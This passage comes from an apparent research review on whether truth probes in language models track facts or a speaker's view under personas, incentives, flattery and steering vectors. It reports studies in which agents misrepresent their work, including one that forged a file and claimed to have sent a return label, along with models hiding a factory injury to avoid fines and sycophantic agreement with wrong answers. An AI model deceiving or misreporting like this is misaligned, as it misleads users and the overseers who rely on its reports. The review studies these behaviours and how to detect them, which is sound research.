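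A probe that reads the model's own answer may also respond to how firmly the model sticks to it. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then froze it and tracked its reading as the user replied. The reading moved towards "correct" on 79 of the 80 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong both at first and when asked again. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer. Cleaned-up answers from Llama-3-8B gave this pattern some support, but it didn't hold on new questions in four other models, so it isn't a general explanation.

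**The probe's training.** Opposite day separates the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. It doesn't separate the truth from what the current speaker sincerely holds, because a chatbot playing a game of opposites can still hold that the Earth is smaller than the Sun. The next table shows which answer would score higher if the probe followed each of these three things, and which one did:

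| Situation | The truth | The expected answer | The speaker's view | Observed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question, no conversation | True answer | True answer | True answer | True answer |
| General question on opposite day | True answer | False answer | True answer | True answer, after training on such cases |
| General question after the chakra conversation | True answer | True answer | True answer | True answer |
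| Chakra question after the chakra conversation | True answer | False answer | False answer | False answer |

Only the speaker's view matches the observed reading in every row. That isn't proof, because the truth signal itself might have reversed for chakras, or the probe might have learned a correction that works only for the opposite-day script, of which the team used a single version. In Jayabahu's terms, truth and the speaker's view are perfectly aliased in the opposite-day training data.

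The closest test of a named role is in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three models, including Gemma 3 27B, short prompts for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and had the models write answers in character. They then placed these answers, and the ordinary assistant's correct ones, in the model's turn under the same persona prompt. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to distinguish the two kinds of answer. A short description of a role can therefore mislead a probe too, at least when the probe reads the model's own answers.

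Further tests showed that many of the eight probes followed properties that usually accompany truth in their training data, such as compliance with an instruction or the likelihood of a response. The team's own probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, did best overall. It also passed a test with characters who privately hold a false belief, such as a woman who believes that 7 × 6 = 13. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the facts remain readable under a persona prompt, and these results extend that finding to answers in the model's own turn. They don't show that the probe would still work in a long conversation.

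Any text before a question can also change the direction that a probe learns. Poulis and colleagues found that control prompts with no instruction to assess truth rotated the direction substantially, though less than prompts with such an instruction. But a general rotation doesn't explain the chakra result, because the same frozen probe still ranked generic answers correctly after the same conversation.

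Nobody has settled what consciousness is or which systems have it, so the experimenters made a judgment call when they counted "No" as the factual answer to a question about qualia. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation partly because its claims are less ambiguous. The model's answers reversed completely there too, so disagreement over consciousness can't be the whole explanation. But chakras aren't an ideal topic either, because Gemma disagreed with more than a fifth of the labels before the conversation began. The team didn't try to talk the model out of a plain fact, such as the boiling point of water.

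The conversations also discussed the subjects of the test questions, whereas the Darwin prompt didn't mention the aether. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that truth probes respond to earlier related sentences, and often to ones that shouldn't affect whether a claim is true. The probe might therefore be measuring whether a claim follows from the conversation so far. The weak effect of the stories suggests that the model's internal representation of truth also depends on whether the text presents its claims as fiction.

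A long conversation may shift a model's character even when no prompt gives it a persona to play. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked this in Qwen 3 32B, with GPT-5 playing the user in 100 conversations on each kind of subject. The model stayed close to its usual assistant character during coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness, which resemble the consciousness conversation.

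The historical personas are only partly comparable to these conversations. Llama took on the role when prompted, so a failure to adopt it can't explain why its truth scores barely moved. The biographical questions and answers were the closest Sturgeon and colleagues came to a conversation, but they often failed to evoke the character. Neither condition had the character argue for its false beliefs over many turns.

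### An experiment that could decide

A direct comparison would test one model, such as Gemma 3 27B, on claims with settled answers, such as "the aether exists". One group of runs would start with a prompt to play Darwin. In a second group, the model would gradually come to speak as Darwin over a long conversation that never mentions the test claims. In a third, the model would argue for those claims. A neutral conversation of the same length would be the control.

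The researchers would then present each claim both as a statement in the user's turn and as a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn. They would apply two frozen probes to both versions. The first would be trained the same way as Lampinen and colleagues' probe. The second would also be trained on other role-played conversations, labeled according to the facts rather than the character's views.

If the readings reversed only in the model's own turn, and did so even with the short prompt, the position of the claim would explain most of the disagreement. If they reversed in both places, but only after the long conversations, that would suggest immersion was the cause. If they reversed only when Darwin had argued for the aether, that would suggest the cause was the content of the conversation. If the second probe still ranked the facts correctly where the first one reversed, the truth would still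 be readable, and the first probe would have been tracking the character's view.

If both probes reversed, the representation of truth might have changed, or the second probe might also have failed to generalize to a new conversation. The researchers could then ask the model, in the same conversation, to step out of character and solve a physics problem whose answer depends on whether the aether exists. A correct solution would show that the model could still use the fact, even though the probes reversed while it was speaking as Darwin.

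## Does a goal or an incentive change the representation when nobody asks for a lie?

People rarely tell a deployed model to lie, but a situation can give it a reason to even when nobody asks. A system prompt may make the model a salesperson for a product with a known defect. A manager may warn the model that it will be replaced if it misses a deadline. A user may state a wrong opinion, or the prompt may contain a hint that favours one answer.

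Such situations make current models much more deceptive. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, wrote 1,532 tasks for AI agents, each in two versions with the same facts, tools and requirements. The neutral version was routine. The other added pressure (such as a threatened penalty), an incentive (such as a reward), an opportunity to cheat because of weak checks, or a conflict between goals. A judge model then decided whether the agent had misrepresented what it had seen or done. These are the deception rates for five of the nine models:

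| Model | Tool use, neutral | Tool use, induced | Long tasks, neutral | Long tasks, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 37% | 2% | 48% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% | 55% | 3% | over 99% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% | 81% | 22% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% | 36% | 58% | 83% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5% | 27% | 33% | 94% |

The rates depend heavily on the tasks and the judge. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put agents under pressure in everyday tasks with simulated apps. Claude Opus 5 produced no deceptive reports among the cases with a clear verdict, but other agents did. One had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

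Both benchmarks compare an agent's report with the record of what it saw and did, so they don't show what the agent represented as true. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes, but on a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the agents' transcripts. Those probes can detect how GLM processes a misleading report, but they don't measure the internal representations of the agent that wrote it.

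### Concealment or a shifted estimate

Suppose a model is selling a phone whose battery overheats, and it tells a customer that the battery is safe. It may represent the battery as dangerous and conceal this. Or the goal of selling the phone may have led it to represent the battery as safe, much as a human salesperson can come to believe the pitch. Only the first case is a lie by the definition used so far.

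A frozen truth probe could distinguish these cases. An experimenter would give the same test report to a model playing a safety inspector and a model playing a seller, then compare truth scores between the two roles for a statement that matters to the sale and for one that doesn't. The scores below are invented and use the calibrated scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

| True statement | Inspector | Seller that conceals | Seller whose estimate has shifted | Seller role that lowers every score |
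|---|---|---|---|---|
| The battery overheats | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The phone has two cameras | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The effect of the goal is the change in the battery's score minus the change in the cameras' score. For the shifted estimate, this is (0.3 − 0.9) − (0.9 − 0.9) = −0.6. It is 0 for concealment and also in the last column, where both scores fall by the same amount. The cameras are needed as a control because Sturgeon and colleagues found that a persona prompt can lower the scores of true and false claims alike.

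A deception probe provides less direct evidence. If it actually detects deception, it should give a high score to a seller that conceals the defect and a low score to one that is sincerely mistaken. A probe that only detects replies that contradict the prompt would give both a high score.

### Lying to avoid a fine

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared deception under an incentive with deception on request in Llama-3.1-70B. Every system prompt described a scenario and included a fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also included an instruction to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit relevant information. In the spontaneous set, it described an incentive instead. In one example, the model compiles a factory's safety logs. According to the incident report, a guard failure on a press injured a worker. Reporting it will bring a stop-work order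 and heavy fines. The user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury.

A judge model sorted the spontaneous replies into honest and deceptive ones. Both kinds came from prompts with an incentive, so a probe trained on them can't succeed just by detecting the incentive. The labels for the instructed replies came from the instruction, so a probe trained on those replies could succeed by recognising the instruction.

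Luikham calculated a deception direction for each set by subtracting the average activations of honest replies from those of deceptive ones. At layer 35, the cosine between the spontaneous and instructed directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for two random directions. The spontaneous and instructed directions therefore share a component but still differ considerably, with angles of about 59 and 64 degrees between them.

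Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better to instructed deception than probes trained on instructed deception did to spontaneous deception. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on honest cases and accuracy on deceptive ones.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, reply | Instructed, reply | 0.999 | 98% |
| Instructed, end of prompt | Spontaneous, reply | 0.918 | 89% |
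| Spontaneous, reply | Spontaneous, reply | 0.981 | 93% |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | Spontaneous, end of prompt | 0.604 | 53% |

Luikham suggests that deception under an incentive leaves subtler traces than instructed lies do, so a probe that can find the subtler traces also finds the plainer ones. The judge's noisier labels may also have kept the probe from relying on details of one setting. A probe trained on instructed deception transferred much worse to spontaneous deception when it had to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart. It classified 99.5% of honest spontaneous replies correctly, but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

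The last row of the table shows that just before the reply began, a probe could barely predict whether the model would deceive. The model may settle on deceiving only as it writes. If the incentive had already changed the model's estimate of the fact in the deceptive cases but not in the honest ones, a probe might have found some difference at this point. The probe's poor prediction is therefore evidence against an early shift, but it is weak because the difference could lie at another token or take a form that a linear probe misses.

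Luikham also steered the model by adding or subtracting each direction in the residual stream at layers 19 to 32. A judge scored the replies for deception from 0 to 100. For the instructed prompts, the unsteered column lists two scores, first under the honest instruction and then under the deceptive one. Luikham steered the honest prompts towards deception and the deceptive prompts towards honesty.

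| Prompts | Unsteered | Towards honesty, instructed direction | Towards honesty, spontaneous direction | Towards deception, instructed direction | Towards deception, spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive, fabrication | 6 | 1 | 4 | 85 | 46 |
| Incentive, omission | 50 | 17 | 14 | 76 | 88 |
| Instruction, fabrication | 0 / 93 | 7 | 38 | 78 | 22 |
| Instruction, omission | 1 / 80 | 14 | 40 | 82 | 81 |

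The instructed directions usually had a larger effect, although the spontaneous direction worked better for omission under an incentive. The model rarely fabricated without steering, so Luikham separately examined the scenarios in which it did. Steering towards honesty with the instructed direction stopped the fabrication in 97% of these scenarios, and the spontaneous direction stopped it in 86%. Random directions stopped it in 35% on average, so some of these fabrications were easy to disrupt.

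The directions that controlled deception most effectively came from the end of the prompt, where the spontaneous probe detected almost nothing. Positions where a probe detects deception well are therefore not necessarily good places to find a direction that controls it.

These results don't show whether the incentive changed what the model represented as true. Luikham probed for deception and didn't measure the truth score of the stated fact. Steering made the model more honest, but the fact stayed in the system prompt, so the model could have recovered it from there even if its estimate had shifted. The results also come from one model and from scenarios that another model wrote.

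### Five kinds of truth and a flattered user

A user's opinion can lead a model to give a wrong answer without any threat or reward. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before exam questions, always naming a wrong answer. Seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters agreed with the user 64% of the time on average. Agreement differed by at most 4.4 percentage points between users who claimed to be beginners and users who claimed to be experts.

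Researchers call such agreement sycophancy, but a model may sometimes agree because it doesn't know the claim is false. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines strict sycophancy as agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false, and its sycophancy data include only facts that a model judges correctly.

To separate sycophancy from ignorance, Ying and colleagues first asked Llama 3.3 70B each question without a user's opinion, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who names an answer. In a sycophantic example, the model abandons its own answer for the user's. In the matching honest example, a user with the same biography names the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't tell the examples apart by detecting agreement. The model switched answers in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident.

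The team also collected five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical claims, facts about fictional worlds, and moral judgments. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 both on sycophantic answers and when the prompt asked for a dishonest person's statements. The team calls the second case "expectation-inverted" lying. A probe trained on it scored 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so in most pairs it ranked the false statement above the true one. A probe trained on all the data together also worked on sycophantic answers.

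Ying and colleagues call their explanation the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. On this view, a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in several domains, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of these directions, and how well it transfers to other domains depends on the mixture.

To predict the transfer between two probes *w*_A and *w*_B, the team used a modified cosine:

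cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √[(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A)(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, the probes (1, 0) and (1, 10) have an ordinary cosine of 0.10, an angle of 84 degrees. If the residual stream consists of two independent numbers with variances of 100 and 0.01, the second number hardly varies, so the probes give nearly the same scores and their modified cosine is 0.995.

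The modified cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The 98% figure is partly expected, because two probes whose scores agree on the test data will usually rank the statements similarly. Still, the angle between two probes can be a poor guide to transfer. Luikham's directions were about 60 degrees apart, yet one probe transferred almost perfectly.

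### Did the truth move, or was the probe too narrow?

Ying and colleagues favour the explanation that ordinary probes were too narrow. Their data partly support this. A probe trained on the sycophantic and honest examples separates them with an AUROC above 0.95. If the user's opinion had completely replaced the model's own estimate, the two kinds of example should look alike inside the model, because in both the model's answer would match what it represents as true.

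However, the probe may have found something other than truth. Its training labels are based on the assumption that the model still holds its original answer, so it could have learned any feature that matches those labels. For example, a model that had really changed its estimate might be less confident in the new answer, and a probe could learn to detect that lower confidence. The ordinary probes' score of about 0.55 is also what we'd expect if the opinion had raised the wrong answer's truth score to the level of the right answer's.

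As a control, an experimenter could write the same wrong answers into the model's turn with no opinion in the prompt and apply the ordinary probes. If the probes still failed, they would be unsuited to such answers. If they worked without the opinion and failed with it, the opinion would have changed the probes' reading.

The causal tests don't settle the matter either. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues isolated general and domain-specific directions by training a probe, removing its direction from the activations and training another. They then pushed the model along each direction as it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured

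log *P*(correct answer) − log *P*(wrong answer).

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general one lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, because a rise of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more than the general one. So a general direction may detect falsehoods well without being what the model uses to choose its answers. But the questions didn't include a user's opinion, so the test doesn't show what the model uses when it gives in to one.

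Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to make it represent sycophancy less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, which had learned only to predict text. In the chat versions they scored 0.62 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, although they didn't test whether one causes the other.

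### Does the right answer form before the model gives in?

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to see which answer each layer favoured. When the prompt contained no user opinion, Llama-3.1-8B began to favour the correct answer around layers 16 to 19. With a wrong opinion in the prompt, it began to favour the user's answer in the same layers and never developed a strong preference for the correct one. So the model doesn't seem to compute the correct answer and then output a different one, but the logit lens misses information that isn't yet in the form of an output token.

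In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for that hidden information. They used questions that the model answered correctly on its own but wrongly when the prompt included an opinion. At each layer, they copied the last token's vector from the run without an opinion into the run with one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the copied vector began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12, although the logit lens showed no clear answer until layer 17. So the opinion had reached the last token before the model retrieved an answer.

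A small group of early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Probes could decode the user's answer from these heads, but not the correct one. The later heads that retrieve the answer carried the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer when it did. Zeroing the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) likewise reports that the heads that determine the answer copy whichever option they attend to, and that persuasion mainly changes which option that is.

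Chen and colleagues found a different mechanism when the user only expressed doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). Only four of the ten early heads with the largest effect were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the others strongly encoded the model's original correct answer, and the team concludes that these heads suppress it. This suggests that a stated opinion works more like a shifted estimate, while doubt alone works more like concealment. The comparison isn't exact, because a head that retrieves an answer shows what the model is about to say, and the model might still represent elsewhere whether that answer is true.

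*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the strongest case for concealment. Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve open models by how strongly each head's output differed between users with right and wrong opinions, and again by how strongly it differed between true and false statements. In the median model, 67% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed the model's accuracy in judging facts (69% before, 70% after). Pandey concludes that models register the user's error and agree anyway.

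The experiment shows that models often register the error, but it doesn't show that they register it when they agree with the user. Pandey's comparison includes prompts on which the model resisted the user. Llama-3.3-70B gave in only 3.5% of the time, so its average signal must come almost entirely from prompts where it resisted. The zeroing result fits equally well with another explanation, that the signal helps a model resist and the model gives in when the signal is weak. Comparing the signal's strength when the same model resists and when it agrees would help separate these explanations.

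*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) comes closer to the needed comparison by contrasting agreement with right claims and agreement with wrong ones in Qwen3-30B. The early layers represented agreement in general, and only later layers separated the two kinds. This suggests that some information about the error is present when the model agrees with a wrong claim, though, as in Ying and colleagues' data, the difference need not be a truth score.

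Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, compared giving in with holding firm on the same question. They looked for a direction at the last token before the reply that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user pushes back. Models of up to 3 billion parameters had no usable direction. Qwen2.5-7B had one with an AUROC of 0.78, and the two larger models reached 0.72 and 0.71. Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B cut its reversals by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter, but removing it from Llama-3.1-8B had no detectable effect.

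Luikham found a much weaker signal at the same point in the text, with an AUROC of 0.60. Part of the difference may come from the prompts. Aamir and Bin Adil varied how the user pushed back, from plain doubt to an appeal to experts. If some kinds of pushback cause more reversals than others, a direction that only distinguishes between them could still predict reversals. In any case, the direction predicts whether the model will change its answer, not which answer it represents as true.

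### Reasoning towards a hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a goal has more time to affect the model. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer already written into the model's own turn, or a metadata tag that named the correct choice.

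Suppose a model answers A without a hint. If a hint favours B and the model switches to B, Mirtaheri and Belkin call its reasoning *motivated*. If the model stays with A, they call the reasoning *resistant*. If the hint favours A and the model answers A, they call it *aligned*. The answer matches the hint in both motivated and aligned cases, so someone who sees only the hint and the answer can't tell them apart. The researchers kept only cases in which the written reasoning didn't mention the hint.

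They trained non-linear probes to separate motivated from aligned cases, using activations from either just before or just after the reasoning. For comparison, they gave GPT-5 nano the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer, and had it judge whether the hint had changed the answer. The early probe did about as well as this monitor. The late probe did better, by a wide margin for Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and a narrower one for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5 nano is a small model, so a stronger monitor might match the late probe. When the early probe also had to distinguish motivated cases from resistant ones, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82.

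Other probes predicted which answer the hint had favoured. On general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, their accuracy in layer 20 of Qwen was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to about chance (25%) in the middle and rose to 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the hint was also easy to recover when the model rejected it, so recovering it doesn't show that the model relied on it.

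The probes may partly detect uncertainty. Models follow a hint more readily when their own answer is uncertain. In an aligned case, the model gives the hinted answer even without the hint, often with confidence. A probe that measured only confidence could therefore separate many motivated cases from aligned ones.

It is also unclear whether a model that reasons its way to the hinted answer ends up representing it as true. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tracked how far reasoning models leaned towards a user's wrong answer at the end of each sentence. Predictions from the models' activations explained up to 74% of the variance in the log ratio of the probabilities of the correct and suggested answers. That ratio measures which answer the model is likely to give, not which one it represents as true. Applying a frozen truth probe to both answers after each sentence could test the latter. If the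 model were only rationalising, its original answer would keep the higher truth score to the end. If the reasoning had persuaded it, the suggested answer's score would overtake the original's along the way.

### The measurement nobody seems to have made

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a goal shifts the truth score of the facts relevant to it. This is the least tested part of the question. Benchmarks of lie detectors, such as Liars' Bench, don't test it either, because a detector can catch a false statement without showing whether the incentive changed the model's estimate of what is true.

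An experimenter could test this with Luikham's existing factory prompt. They could run it with and without the threatened fines, and apply a frozen truth probe to "A guard failure injured a worker", to its denial, and to a fact about the factory that doesn't affect the fines. However, the prompt states outright that the guard failed, so the fines could change the probe's estimate only slightly. The probe could also be reading a copy of that statement from the prompt, as it could with the stated bit in Jayabahu's game.

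A better version would give the model mixed evidence, such as one witness who blames the guard and another who says the worker had removed it, so that the model would have to form its own estimate. The experimenter could then give the model a reason to blame the guard in some runs and a reason to clear it in others. If the truth scores differed between the two groups, the experimenter could remove the incentive and ask the model to bet on what an independent inspection would find. If the model still bet on the answer the incentive had favoured, that would suggest that the goal had changed its estimate and not just its report.

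## What does adding a steering vector do to the truth reading?

A prompt gives a model a goal or a character in words, and those words may themselves affect a truth probe. A steering vector can push behaviour in a similar direction without changing the text. To make one, researchers run a model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as requests to act maliciously and requests to act helpfully, and record the activations at one layer. They then subtract one average from the other:

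*v* = (average activation, first set) − (average activation, second set)

In a later run, they replace each activation vector *h* at that layer with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push, and a negative *α* pushes the opposite way.

### Why every truth score moves by the same amount

A linear truth probe at the same layer gives a statement the score *w*·*h* + *b*. After steering, the score is

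*w*·(*h* + *αv*) + *b* = (*w*·*h* + *b*) + *α*(*w*·*v*)

The added term doesn't contain *h*, so it is the same for every statement. It cancels when we subtract a false statement's score from a true one's, so neither the gap between them nor the AUROC can change.

But a fixed cut-off can fail. Suppose true statements score +2, false ones score −2, and the probe's cut-off is 0.

| Steering | True statements | False statements | Gap | Probe's verdicts |
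|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −2 | 4 | All correct |
| Shift of +3 | +5 | +1 | 4 | Everything is "true" |
| Shift of −3 | −1 | −5 | 4 | Everything is "false" |

On the scale calibrated before steering, the shift of +3 raises the reading for false statements from 0 to 0.75 and for true statements from 1 to 1.75. Because both rise equally, the higher reading for false statements does not by itself indicate a changed belief. Refitting a difference-of-means probe would give the same direction *w*, since both averages have moved by *αv*, and only the cut-off would need to change.

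The size of the shift depends on the angle between *v* and *w*. If the two are perpendicular, the truth scores don't change, however much the vector changes the model's behaviour. A "malicious" vector may overlap with *w* simply because the malicious replies used to make it contained more falsehoods.

### What later layers do with the push

The original gap carries over to later layers, but what each of them adds can widen, shrink or oppose it, because a layer's computation isn't linear. Suppose part of the next layer receives the truth score *x* and outputs

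*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*) − 2 max(0, *x* − 2)

| Steering | *f* for true statements | *f* for false statements | Gap in *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Shift of +3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Shift of −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shift of +3 did not change the ranking one layer earlier, but it now reverses this part of the signal. The shift of −3 erases that part. A probe at a later layer may reverse too, depending on how large such contributions are compared with the gap that carried over. Steering can also change which earlier tokens a later layer attends to.

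Later layers sometimes cancel the effect of a steering vector. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B rate the emotions in short stories, and trained linear probes to predict those ratings from its activations. When they steered along a probe's weights at one layer, the change faded within a few layers and the ratings hardly changed. Steering at seven layers at once changed the ratings, as did using a difference-of-means vector at a single layer. These probes predict emotion ratings rather than truth, but the result shows why a probe reading taken only at the steered layer can overstate the effect of steering.

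A model can also recover from steering later in its reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards irrelevant topics at every token it generated. In 3.8% of replies, the model broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then improved its answer, although the vector was still active. Without steering, models never restarted in 7,892 trials. Much of the effect is a reaction to the text already in the reply, because an unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time. A truth reading taken early in a steered reply may therefore not hold for the rest of it.

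### Vectors meant to make a model truthful

Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention in 2023, using truth probes to decide where to steer. Each probe read a single attention head, and the best one predicted truthfulness with 83.3% accuracy, according to *Steering* (2024) by Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii. The team shifted the outputs of the most truth-related heads along their truth directions. This raised the Alpaca model's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Gains on three other benchmarks were smaller. These figures measure the model's answers, so they don't show how the shift changed its truth scores for particular claims.

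A constant push towards "true" raises the truth reading of true and false claims alike, so it is a little surprising that the method works. The result may depend on the task. When a model judges a finished statement, the push can make it accept falsehoods. *How Context Shapes Truth* reports that steering along truth vectors switched the true/false label on almost every test prompt in three of four models, but left most of Qwen's labels unchanged. When a model writes its own answer, the same push may instead favour the continuations that usually follow truthful text.

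Representation engineering, a broader approach proposed by Zou and colleagues in 2023, finds directions for concepts and uses them both to read a model and to control it. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its methods, which pairs activations at random, finds the main direction among their differences, and adds such a direction at every layer up to a target. When directions are added at several layers, the shift is constant only at the first. Using the same direction to read and steer also makes the test circular, because steering raises the score along *v* by *α*|*v*|² by arithmetic alone. Checking for an effect on truth therefore requires a separate probe.

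A steering vector built from examples of agreeing with users' opinions can also change factual answers. The 2023 post *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* described a vector made from 5,000 pairs of texts, with one answer in each pair matching the user's opinion and the other contradicting it. Adding the vector to Llama-2-7B lowered the model's performance on TruthfulQA, and subtracting it raised performance. When asked where fortune cookies came from, the model answered "China" with the vector added. With the vector subtracted, it called the origin "a bit of a mystery", which is closer to the truth.

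The post's explanation is that flattery and repeating misconceptions share a direction. A commenter suggested comparing the flattery vector with vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as big and small. Many TruthfulQA questions have two obvious answers, the popular one and the correct one, so almost any disturbance might move a model from one to the other. The experiment measured only answers, so it can't show whether the model steered toward flattery still represented the misconceptions as false.

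### Vectors for characters

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a written description of a trait, from which an automated procedure produces contrasting prompts and takes the difference of means. Developers can add the vector to express the trait, subtract it to suppress the trait, or use it to monitor the trait.

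Three common persona vectors involve falsehoods in different ways. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes an *evil* character as using deception as a tool, a *sycophantic* one as telling users what they want to hear, and a *hallucinating* one as inventing plausible details when uncertain. An evil character's lies should get low truth scores if steering leaves the model's representation of the facts intact. A hallucinated detail might score near the middle because the model never represented it as true or false. Counting false answers alone would not reveal this difference.

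There is little evidence on how persona vectors affect factual knowledge. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that scores on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, held steady or improved slightly. But its method sets the steering strength separately for each prompt, and on MMLU the strength was almost zero, so that test involved hardly any steering. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, cites work in which vectors controlled personality traits well but often made the text incoherent when the target was a particular public figure. A vector for Charles Darwin might therefore make the text incoherent before it had any clear effect on what the model represents about the aether.

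*Who's asking?* (2024) comes a little closer to a truth reading. Its vectors changed the model's picture of the user. The researchers started a reply with "The statement that you exhibit [persona] characteristics is" and compared the model's preference for "true" or "false" as the next word. The vectors moved that preference in the expected direction, even though the system prompt included an instruction to answer truthfully. This test measures the model's likely output about the user, and a truth probe might or might not give the same result.

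*The Assistant Axis* examined a vector for the chatbot's usual character. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, with up to 1,200 replies per role, and averaged the activations over each reply. They computed the vector by subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations at a middle layer.

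Steering the models away from the assistant made them more likely to claim another identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, an unsteered Qwen named the laboratory that developed it, while the steered Qwen said it was born in São Paulo. A judge model classified such replies by the identity they expressed. The comparison didn't use truth scores, so it doesn't show whether Qwen still represented the São Paulo claim as false.

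The researchers also limited how far a model could drift, by a method called activation capping. With *v* scaled to length 1 and a minimum value *τ*, each capped layer computes

*h*′ = *h* − *v* min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Capping raises *h*·*v* to *τ* if it is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Capping cut harmful answers to prompts with a malicious persona by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks, including a general knowledge test.

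That is good evidence that capping preserves useful knowledge. It is weaker evidence about the vector that made Qwen claim a Brazilian birthplace, because capping pushes the model towards the ordinary assistant, while that vector pushes it away.

Capping can also change the gap between true and false statements at the layer where it acts. Suppose *w*·*v* is 0.5 and *τ* is 4. Capping leaves a true statement with *h*·*v* = 5 unchanged, but it raises a false statement's *h*·*v* from 2 to 4, which adds 1 to its truth score and shrinks a gap of 4 to 3. Ablation, which removes a direction completely, also moves different statements by different amounts.

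### Reading truth while the vector is on

*Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that researchers rarely use internal readouts to check whether steering moved a model's representations as intended. It adds such readouts for a persona vector, but they measure the steered concept, not truth. Sturgeon and colleagues measured truth scores, but they induced personas with prompts, conversations and training, not steering vectors. There seems to be no published experiment that applies a truth probe while a persona or goal vector is active, although one may exist.

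Llama 3.3 70B would suit the direct test because researchers have already used it for both the historical statements and the Assistant Axis. They could make one vector from replies as Darwin and another from the axis, add each at layer 40 of 80, and apply frozen truth probes at that layer and several later ones. Layer 56 would be a good later layer to include because Sturgeon and colleagues' probe worked there on chat-formatted text.

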